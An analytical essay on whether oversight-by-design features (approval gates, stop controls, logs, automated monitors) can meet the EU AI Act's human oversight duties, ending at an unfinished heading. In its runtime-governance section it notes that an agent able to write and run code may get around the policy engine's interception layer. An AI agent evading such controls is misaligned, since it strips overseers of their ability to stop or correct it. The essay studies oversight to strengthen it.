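# Can technical design substitute for legal human oversight duties?

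## What the AI Act requires and what oversight products claim

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, and its heaviest duties apply to organisations that make or use high-risk systems, meaning those in a use or product that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. Among other duties, the organisation that makes a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it must assign capable people to do so.

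Sellers of oversight-by-design products promise that a product's structure will satisfy human oversight duties. The software may hold each decision until a person approves it, have a stop button, or log every step. The promise is a structural claim, meaning that it rests on how the system is built and gives no evidence of how people use it. The opposite worry is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts policies, roles or features that appear to obey a law but don't change what the law was meant to change.

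The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as an employer does with a recruitment tool. A deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one (Article 25, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 14 covers the provider's part of the human oversight duty, and Article 26 covers the deployer's.

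### The provider's half: Article 14

Article 14 has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026. The first requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons (humans, not companies) can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. A control that works perfectly but prevents no harm would therefore be hard to reconcile with the second paragraph.

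The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. On its face, this wording lets a provider rely on built-in measures alone, which gives structural claims some support in the text.

The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The system must reach the deployer in a condition that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

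- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, above all where the system advises on decisions that people take;
- interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available;
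- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two abilities depend on controls that an engineer can install and test before the product ships, while the first three depend on what a person knows and notices. A provider can support those three with displays, warnings and good documentation, but whether an overseer understands the system's limits depends partly on the overseer, whom the provider will usually never meet.

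According to *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, and should keep the system responsive to its human operator. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer judge whether, when and how to intervene, and mentions overseers' competence, training and authority. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

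Paragraph five adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Under the recital, the two people may come from one organisation or several, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry of each check could be enough.

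This is the only place where Article 14 itself prescribes an approval step, and it also prescribes the qualities of the approvers. For every other high-risk system, an approval step is one measure that a provider may choose, and nothing in the article identifies it as sufficient or necessary.

### The deployer's half: Article 26

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, the central provision for deployers, requires them to assign oversight to people who are competent, trained and authorized to act, and who get "the necessary support". These conditions are separate. A recruiter may know the software well and still lack authority if reversing its recommendation requires a manager's signature that the manager never gives.

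Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It also preserves their duties under other laws, which for an employer include labour and anti-discrimination law. Paragraph 5 adds a continuing duty to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use. If deployers have reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law.

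*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act specifies design requirements for providers in some detail, while its only explicit oversight obligation on deployers is to use competent people with the knowledge, training and authority to act. Compliance with this obligation is not easy to prove. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

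The instructions for use connect the provider's duties to the deployer's. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow them. Oversight can still fail if the provider designs the system for a skilled reviewer whom the employer deploying it never appoints, or if the employer appoints a skilled reviewer but buys a tool that displays only a score.

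### When the duties start to apply

Neither half applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm says the duties were delayed because many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures that businesses would need were still in preparation.

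Under Article 111(2) as amended, a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that a private employer buys in 2026 and leaves as it is could therefore stay outside the human oversight duty indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if they are unchanged, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the deadline as August 2030.

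There is little official guidance so far. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements themselves to later guidelines. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU product law, will carry out day-to-day checks of AI systems. Providers will also be able to use harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The European standard on human oversight is still a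 draft. For now, any statement about what authorities will accept as human oversight is an inference from other areas of law.

### What the products do to a decision

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how CV-screening tools usually work. The software extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into vectors (lists of numbers that let a computer compare texts), and scores each applicant by similarity to the job description or through a language model's recommendation. It then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the final decision. Suppose a provider sells an employer such a tool with a mandatory approval step. The tool proposes an invitation or a rejection for each applicant, and nothing reaches the applicant until a recruiter has opened the proposal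 and approved or changed it.

The approval step does not take the tool out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. The Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), state that human involvement "has no effect" on classification. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that this is because a person in the process changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a seller cannot also use that oversight as grounds for excluding a system from the category.

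An approval step, or approval gate, halts a decision partway and waits for a person. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own), turns Article 14 into such a rule for company purchasing. When an agent issues a purchase order above a set threshold, the software suspends the order and refers it to a designated employee, who has ten minutes to approve, deny or modify it. If no decision arrives, the software denies the order. It also records each transition. Denial by default is cautious for purchase orders, but a CV-screening tool that copied this rule would harm applicants by rejecting everyone whom the recruiter had not reached in time. A safer gate would leave those applications open.

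Override and stop controls do not affect the normal workflow until somebody uses them. With an override, the recruiter changes a single result, for instance by moving a rejected applicant to the interview list. A stop control halts the whole tool, and for CV screening a safe state would presumably mean that pending applications go to a human queue. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them, lists override and supervision as separate checks. For manual override, the assessor confirms that an operator can take control at any time. For supervisory control, the assessor must establish whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and inspecting the software alone is unlikely to settle that.

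An alert might direct attention to a CV that the tool could not parse properly, a score close to the cut-off, or a sudden shift in the share of applicants the tool rejects. Nothing draws attention to a decision that triggers no alert, so the protection depends on how well the provider predicted which errors would occur. Alerts can support the first three abilities in Article 14(4), which approval and stop buttons alone do little to support.

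Decision logs record what the tool proposed, who responded, when, and with what result, but they do not change the decision the recruiter faces. The Act requires providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log helps only if somebody reads it. It can then show that a recruiter approved every proposal within seconds, but not what a slower recruiter was thinking.

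Automated monitors are programs, sometimes AI models themselves, that check another system's behaviour against rules and let a decision through, block it or send it to a person. In recruitment, a monitor could hold back a batch of proposals in which one group of applicants fares much worse than another. The policy engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) combines a monitor with an approval gate. It checks an agent's proposed action against current policies, pauses where a policy calls for human approval, shows the responsible person the relevant steps that led to the action, and logs the person's answer. The software therefore selects which decisions a person sees. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, so the monitor itself cannot be the overseer.

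The literature disagrees about whether an approval gate counts as human oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls the pause for approval a "direct implementation" of Article 14, though it concedes that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article and defeat its purpose. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes an approver, who is a necessary link in each decision, from an overseer, who supervises a running system and can intervene without taking part in every decision. By that definition, a recruiter who only rubber-stamps the tool's proposals would be part of the process without overseeing it. The text of Article 14 does not use this distinction, and a recruiter could in principle do both jobs, but the objection is fair against any seller who treats having a gate as sufficient for oversight.

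### Three claims a seller may make

The most modest claim, and often a true one, is that a product's design makes oversight possible. The provider of the CV-screening tool can demonstrate that no rejection goes out without approval, that the recruiter can reverse any proposal, and that the stop control works. A buyer can check all of this on a test system.

A bolder seller claims that the product meets the provider's duty. The product must then satisfy all of Article 14, including the requirements that people can oversee the system effectively, understand it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. The approval step gives the recruiter a chance to disregard the tool's output, but it does not by itself help the recruiter see why an applicant scored badly or notice that the tool misreads foreign qualifications. To support the claim, the provider would need to show that the rest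 of the design does this for the people likely to use it. Even then, the claim would cover only part of what the Act requires. Punzi and colleagues call technical compliance a first level of conformity, and full compliance also depends on organisational procedures suited to the sector.

The third possible claim, that buying the product meets the deployer's duty, is much harder to reconcile with the text, because Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers and give them training, authority and support. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds its proposed framework compatible, at first sight, with the design requirements of Article 14, but must then ask who is to be responsible for the oversight, since Article 26(2) gives deployers the task of assigning it. A product can help. For example, the CV-screening tool could refuse approvals from anyone who has not completed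 a training course. But the employer still decides who takes the course, how many applications that person handles in a day, and what happens to a recruiter who often disagrees with the software.

Sellers have a legal reason to keep these claims separate. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials, and according to the draft guidelines, intended purpose matters for assessing compliance as well as for classification. If a provider promises in a brochure that one recruiter can safely approve a whole day's applications in a few minutes, an authority could plausibly treat that as a condition of use that the provider must design for.

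The seller of an oversight add-on may have no duty under Article 14 or Article 26, so authorities may be unable to enforce either article against the company making the claim. If the maker of the CV-screening tool integrates an approval layer supplied by a separate company, the maker remains the provider. Article 25(4) then requires a written agreement between the two on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. If the employer adds the layer itself, it remains a deployer, unless the change is a substantial modification that makes it a provider too.

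### Two older kinds of rule

Data protection by design is the nearest precedent. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires controllers, the organisations that decide why and how personal data are used, to build effective safeguards into their processing from the start. In *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, Dewitte cites the EU cybersecurity agency's description of the approach as a process with technological and organisational components, and stresses that it involves more than privacy-enhancing technology. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, but Dewitte also records a recurring complaint among legal scholars that Article 25 is too vague to enforce meaningfully. One of them, Ari Waldman, considers it so vague that it is meaningless.

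Management-based regulation, a broader category, requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them, without prescribing the technique or the result. Much of the AI Act works this way. Providers must run a risk management system and a documented quality management system, which includes written procedures for design, testing and verification and an accountability framework for management and staff. Providers choose most of the content of both. Article 14 also specifies abilities that overseers must have but leaves the measures to the provider.

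Under both kinds of rule, regulators have had to make the decision that market surveillance authorities will face from December 2027: whether a safeguard a firm has built, or a plan it has written, complies with the law or only appears to. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so authorities have had years to make such decisions, and the outcomes are evidence of how regulators reason when a firm cites a feature to meet a legal requirement of effectiveness. The parallel is imperfect because the GDPR's design duty binds the controller, who is usually closer to the AI Act's deployer, whereas Article 14 binds the company that makes the system. A data protection decision against an employer may therefore be a better guide to deployers' duties under Article 26 than to the liability of the firm that sold the software.

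## The view that good design can meet the duty

Some engineers, philosophers and compliance specialists argue that good design can do much of what the human oversight duty requires. Their combined case has four premises. First, Article 14 regulates how providers build a system. Second, it lets them secure oversight through built-in measures. Third, a technical gate is more dependable than a written procedure, which a hurried employee can skip. Fourth, some systems act too fast or too often for a person to review each step, so only controls set in advance can work. The conclusion is that a provider who builds the right controls has met the duty. The writers who defend individual premises mostly do not draw that conclusion.

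### What the text allows

Article 14 sets requirements for the system and its oversight measures, even in the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. An authority assessing a provider's compliance would presumably start with the product.

The main textual argument comes from Article 14(3), which in the European Commission's consolidated text calls for "either one or both" of built-in measures and measures left to the deployer. That wording allows built-in measures alone. The legislators required particular people in the biometric rule but set no such requirement for CV screening, so a seller can argue that the provider may rely on software there.

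Approval gates clearly fit the built-in type. The compliance checklist of Punzi and colleagues lists "mandatory human intervention steps" as an example of a measure that a provider can embed before the sale. The checklist also includes a question about whether overseers have adequate training to recognise the risks, so it does not treat the embedded step as sufficient on its own.

A criticism of the Act in *Regulating AI Agents* gives a further reason to prefer built-in measures. The paper argues that providers that do not embed measures must specify them for deployers, but that nothing obliges deployers to implement them. That is hard to reconcile with the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), also disagrees, saying in its non-binding guide to human oversight that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement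 them. Built-in measures have a practical advantage under either reading, because a built-in gate comes with the software, while an employer can neglect an instruction even if the law obliges it to comply.

### Gates against written procedures

An employer's handbook may tell recruiters to read every CV before they reject anyone, but a busy recruiter can ignore it, and nobody may notice. A software gate prevents this by holding each rejection until the recruiter opens the file.

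*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes a similar distinction for software. Compliance is voluntary if the agent can choose whether to consult the policy engine, and enforced if the engine sits between the agent and every action. The paper argues that a guarantee can be verified only when compliance is enforced. Instructions in a prompt make a violation less likely but do not prevent it. *SARC*, by Gaston Besanson, ranks four places to put a rule, from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the code that plans and dispatches the agent's steps, the tools the agent uses, and infrastructure outside the agent, such as a permissions system. Besanson calls a hard legal constraint that exists only in a prompt "an aspiration".

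Besanson also ran a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. No action that broke a hard constraint got through, provided the checks recognised every violation exactly. When Besanson made the checks err or fail, more violations got through as the checks' error rate rose. The experiment shows that a gate does what its rule specifies, but it doesn't test whether the rule translates the law well.

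According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a person can intervene in the sense of Article 14 when they can withdraw an agent's permission mid-task and a control point can stop a call. A consent screen that appears only before the work starts allows neither.

The closest thing to a vendor's case for this premise is an engine from the company Kyvvu, which *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* uses as its reference implementation. Agents call the engine before each step and wait for its decision. By the paper's definition, this counts as enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call. The paper acknowledges that an agent that can write and run code may get around the interception layer, that Kyvvu's risk scores have not been calibrated against real violation rates, and that whether the product is sufficient depends on the regulatory context.

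A gate is therefore better than a handbook at ensuring that a review step happens, but not obviously better at ensuring that the recruiter reads the material before clicking. Experiments on human reviewers have documented this weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the frequency of prompts as an unsolved research problem, because too many prompts produce mechanical approval, while with too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step. It also objects to prompts that contain only the question "allow this action?", because such prompts do not show people what authority they are lending.

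### When nobody can review every step

*SARC* models the limits of review as a queueing problem. If λ proposals arrive per hour, and each of c reviewers can handle μ per hour, the average wait is P / (cμ − λ), where P is the probability that a new proposal has to wait. With a single reviewer, P is λ/μ. A purchasing manager who needs an average of three minutes per order can handle 20 an hour. If 15 orders arrive each hour, the average wait is 9 minutes. At 18 an hour it is 27 minutes, and at 20 the queue grows without limit. Under the ten-minute limit in *SARC*'s purchasing example, a modest rise in volume would turn many reviews into automatic refusals.

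Besanson's remedies are to hire more reviewers, change what triggers a review, or block the action outright. The provider doesn't control the first, because even if the product includes a review gate, whether anyone reviews the action in time depends on the deployer's staffing.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux, proposes a different solution. Its example is an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every action, she loses the efficiency that led her to delegate, but reviewing only overall patterns afterwards means she learns of some harms too late to prevent them.

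The proposal moves most of her work to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she specifies a "normative agenda": what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations count when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. At run time, the agent's training and technical barriers keep it to the agenda, while tripwires and uncertainty thresholds prompt her to intervene. Afterwards, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If she found that it had a sensible reason for declining each meeting, but that most of the people it turned away were students who wanted supervision, she would write her commitment to students into the next version.

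This scheme places three demands on the system, and the paper matches them with Article 14(4):

- People must be able to read the agent's record against the agenda, across many actions as well as one by one. This corresponds to understanding and monitoring the system.
- The agenda must be able to hold reasons and exceptions without flattening them into a list of rules. This helps overseers interpret the output correctly.
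- Revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough to matter. Together with the technical barriers, this supports the abilities to override and to stop.

The mapping leaves out Article 14(4)(b), which covers awareness of automation bias. This matters because someone who inspects an agent's justifications for its own choices may trust them too readily.

The paper only partly supports sellers of oversight by design. In its account, anticipatory oversight adds to live intervention rather than replacing it. It also requires substantial work from the person in charge, who must keep inspecting and revising. Without that work, the agenda and its records can become "oversight theatre". The paper describes its approach as one layer of a wider regime, "not a stand-alone solution". According to the paper, present-day agents probably do not meet its three demands. Where they do not, it recommends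 postponing the high-risk deployment, but it leaves open whether going ahead would breach Article 14.

AESIA draws nearly the opposite conclusion from high volume. Its guide states that in high-risk uses a person usually needs to validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against relying on people to reverse actions later, since damage to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* disputes the idea that more approvals mean more protection. It contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and so seems to require a person to take part in the decision. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which a supervisor who takes no part in individual decisions may provide better.

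Each position is plausible for some systems. AESIA's worked examples are a doctor who checks an insulin dose and an official who checks a grant of aid, and both have time to do so. A recruiter also has time, since a rejection letter can wait a day. The seller of a CV-screening tool can argue that there are many applications to review, but hardly that the decisions must be fast. The argument from speed fits agents that take many small actions in quick succession better, and the draft European standard on oversight has a clause for when real-time intervention is infeasible.

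If nobody can review each step a system takes, step-by-step review is the wrong safeguard, but that doesn't show that the available alternative is adequate. Article 14 has no exemption for systems that people cannot oversee. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Once the duties apply, a provider may be unable to sell such an agent lawfully for high-risk uses.

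### Letting monitors supply the evidence

A more modest role for automation came up in June 2026 on Futurium, a European Commission forum where contributors post their own views. Thokozile Phiri opened the thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* with the case of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asked whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and whether intervention was possible at that moment.

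Remy Wehrung doubted that many organisations would rely on employees to supervise and document every decision. Wehrung proposed AI monitoring agents that would run alongside the operational system, record the context of each decision and the opportunities to intervene, and assess whether the legal conditions for oversight were met at the time. People would still oversee the operational system.

Royce Priem's contribution strengthens the case for building this in. Whether a decision was still reversible when the clinician acted is a fact about the running system, and later paperwork cannot reconstruct it if nothing recorded it at the time. Mototsugu Shiraki replied to Wehrung that a monitor can verify that an oversight step took place but cannot supply the content of the human decision, such as what the clinician was trying to protect and why. Phiri and Shiraki each promote their own recording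 framework, so they have an interest in the problem, but Shiraki's objection is sound. A monitor could establish that a recruiter had the full CV on screen for 40 seconds and could still have changed the result, but not that the recruiter understood why the score was low.

Article 14 does not require a human to compile the evidence, and the Act already provides for high-risk systems to generate logs automatically. Wehrung's proposal therefore looks compatible with the text as long as the monitor reports on human oversight and does not replace it.

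Professional assessors face the same difficulty. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, sorts its verification methods into controls, which examine processes, documentation and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human agency and oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks. An assessor who followed this scheme could confirm that an override exists and that logs resist tampering without finding out whether overseers catch errors.

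Design can help with such a test. AESIA suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment so that deployers can see whether staff notice. This would address the automation bias that the anticipatory framework's mapping leaves out. It works only if the deployer runs the exercise and acts on the results.

### From "allowed" to "enough"

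The argument is weakest where it moves from "the provider may use built-in measures" to "built-in measures are enough". Article 14(3) concerns the kinds of measure a provider may choose. Article 14(1) requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system, and Article 14(4) lists what those persons must be able to do. Paragraph 4 applies "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so a provider that chooses only built-in measures still has to satisfy it.

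Defenders have a good reply in the wording of Article 14(4), which requires that overseers "are enabled", and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not make the provider guarantee that they oversee well, or at all. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, states that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. AESIA, by contrast, reads the article as requiring human presence at some point in the process. For providers, the wording favours the first reading, since the Act deals with assigning overseers in Article 26. On that reading, a provider could comply even if one of its customers lets staff approve everything unread.

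The reply narrows the provider's duty but does not remove it. Overriding is one of five abilities, and it is little use to a recruiter who cannot tell which rejections are wrong. The paragraph also refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", which suggests that the provider must design for the recruiters likely to do the job rather than for an ideal expert. It is also unsettled how effective the oversight must be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" from which to derive a threshold. Proving the ability is another problem. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whether it can be certified depends on how large a commitment courts will enforce against a company when outcomes turn out badly, which implies that inspecting the product may not be enough.

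Besanson's *SARC*, which goes furthest in turning Article 14 into code, also describes itself as "necessary but not sufficient" for the compliance of high-risk systems. It warns that a system whose records show no violations of its specification is "auditable but not compliant" if that specification gets the law wrong.

No authority has yet applied Article 14, but its wording probably allows a provider to meet its own duty through design alone, if the design actually gives the likely overseers all five abilities. That will usually take more than a gate, a stop button and a log.

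If the argument succeeds, it supports a seller's claim that a product meets the provider's duty, along with the weaker claim that the product makes oversight possible. It does not support a seller's claim that buying the product meets the deployer's duty. The best reply to the textual objection counts against that claim, because if Article 14 requires the provider only to enable oversight, someone else has to carry it out, and Article 26 makes that the deployer's responsibility.

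## The view that the duty stays with people and organisations

On the opposing view, good design is necessary for human oversight but cannot fulfil the whole duty, because part of the duty concerns people and workplaces. Its main textual basis is Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

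A supplier cannot build the conditions for effective human oversight into a tool. A CV-screening tool may require a recruiter's approval, but the employer controls the recruiter's training time, caseload and freedom to disagree. The recruiter's competence also depends on knowing both the vacancies and the tool's weak points.

A supplier could come closer to meeting the oversight duty by selling the work of trained reviewers along with the software. Article 26(2) refers to natural persons, not employees, so it may allow outside reviewers. But the supplier would then be relying on its staff and could no longer claim that design alone meets the duty. The employer would still have to assign those reviewers and let their decisions stand.

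### Who controls the causes of automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) compare the Act's division of responsibility with what psychologists know about over-reliance on machines. As far as they can tell, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and it names only automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but Article 26 does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this focus on providers to European product safety law, which places its main duties on manufacturers.

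Psychologists have linked automation bias to many factors. Some concern the person, such as tiredness, conscientiousness, training and whether they have to answer for the outcome. Others concern the job, such as workload, task complexity and the social environment. The design of the interface and the information it presents also matter. A provider controls the interface and the instructions for use, while a deployer controls workload, training, the working environment and the choice of staff. The Act places its only express duty about automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of the causes, although the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation.

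Laux and Ruschemeier would narrow this gap by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They argue that the "necessary" competence, training and support depend on what Article 14 expects overseers to be able to do. Deployers would then also have to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, insofar as deployers control its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading plausible, but no court has ruled on it. If courts accepted it, an employer that overloaded its recruiters could not defend itself by pointing to a warning on the screen.

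Design still matters a good deal on this account. Laux and Ruschemeier cite American proposals to reduce racial and gender bias in court. These include reminders built into the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that can reveal a pattern of biased decisions. A provider could build versions of all four into a CV-screening tool. But they may not work as well there, because psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention rather than social prejudice.

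The word "aware" is also a problem because some effective measures do not raise awareness. If an employer halves a recruiter's caseload, the recruiter may catch more errors without becoming more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read Article 14(4)(b) as requiring them only to tell overseers that the bias exists. They would interpret the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

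Such measures can also go too far. A provider that fears a fine might design the interface to make overseers distrust the tool, and they could then reject sound outputs. This would harm the deployer and the people whom the decisions affect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, the legislators may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift decisions to the machine. In their view, even full compliance with both articles would not stop a decision from counting as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

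### Why a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce

Awareness is a state of mind. Courts establish other states of mind, such as intent in criminal trials, but Laux and Ruschemeier find several obstacles to establishing awareness here.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject the defence, which a provider might raise, that it only had to enable awareness and is not responsible for what a particular overseer noticed. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that this requirement loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether a warning achieved its aim. Their reading conflicts with the argument that the words "are enabled" limit the provider's duty. Both readings have support in the text, and they may be partly compatible. It seems reasonable to expect a provider to find out whether its warnings work on typical users, but harsh to hold it responsible when a customer's exhausted staff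 ignore them.

Actual over-reliance could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed, but somebody would have to prove that it occurred, and one decision will rarely be enough. A recruiter who approves a mistaken rejection may have deferred to the tool, been careless, or read the CV and agreed. Psychologists usually detect this bias in experiments with many decisions, and restaging a workplace as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Standardised tests might help one day, but the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to measure unconscious bias, is not an encouraging precedent because psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. An expert could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

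The right decision is also often unclear, even in hindsight. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from research on human oversight in which a provider declares that its hiring tool selects every group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate (30%) is only 75% of the men's (40%), which is below the provider's threshold. An overseer could still reasonably consider the shortlist fair, because one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold also doesn't bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law. That law has so far relied more on context than on statistics. If the overseer approves the shortlist, nobody can tell from the figures alone whether the overseer exercised judgment or simply deferred to the tool.

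An authority may struggle to prove that a provider failed to enable awareness, so one that gives only a token warning could escape a penalty. Providers will find it equally hard to prove that their products keep overseers aware. But Laux and Ruschemeier are mostly concerned with proof after something has gone wrong. An authority that inspects a product beforehand could ask how the provider tested it on users.

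They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep their knowledge up to date. Testing a particular oversight arrangement for the bias might provide the best evidence, but they doubt that standards bodies would want to impose that cost on every high-risk system. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

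### What a run-time record can prove

Expert testimony would rely heavily on logs, so it matters what logs can establish. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, distinguishes what a record must contain to be usable in answering a legal question from what it can then prove.

Janssen's test covers yes-or-no questions about specific events. A record answers such a question only if there is a procedure that reliably derives the true answer from the record's contents. For that, the record needs two features:

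- Typing links a recorded event to a legal category, for instance by marking a file as protected data.
- A relation connects events or people in the way the question requires. It may show that one piece of information came from another, or that a permission was valid when somebody used it.

One of Janssen's four worked questions is whether a human was able to intervene. An ordinary log from the CV-screening tool might show that a rejection was sent at 10:42 after approval from the recruiter's account, but not whether the recruiter had the authority to reverse it at that moment, or how long they had to do so before it was sent. The log would have to include both for anyone to answer Janssen's question.

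In another example, one of a company's AI agents reads confidential documents about a deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. The company permits each action, but a breach occurs if information from the documents reaches the desk. Nobody can detect this breach from a log that lists both actions without tracing the information. Making the log tamper-evident does not help, because that only lets people check whether it was altered later. The log might still satisfy part of the Act's separate duty to record events automatically.

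Janssen notes that a record with both features may still be incomplete, mislabelled or made in bad faith, and that the person it describes may have been incompetent or acted too late. The two features provide "legibility, not truthfulness". A well-structured record can therefore help to show that a provider or deployer met its duties, but in Janssen's view keeping the record does not fulfil them.

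The test also excludes evaluative and statistical properties, such as fairness and robustness. By the same logic, it would exclude whether recruiters are competent or tend to over-rely on the tool, since that depends on a pattern across many decisions. A good log could show that a recruiter was able to reverse one rejection. An expert would still have to judge whether the recruiter oversees the tool well, though thousands of log entries might help.

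Janssen's claim about what records must contain is close to true by definition, since no record can settle a question that depends on information it leaves out. The claim's usefulness depends on how many real logs lack these features, and Janssen acknowledges that the test may be trivial if records in use already have them. In a planned experiment, three panels of experts will receive the same cases, one with a bare log, one with a log that also shows where information came from, and one with a record that has both typing and relations. There are no results yet, and even a clear result would not show how many commercial products lack these features, because the researchers will supply the records themselves.

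No experiment is needed to show that records do not discharge the duty, because Article 26(2) requires an employer to assign trained people, and a complete file about training cannot replace the training. This limits what a supplier can promise when it sells logging as compliance. The product may help an employer that has met its duty to prove it.

### What the draft classification guidelines add

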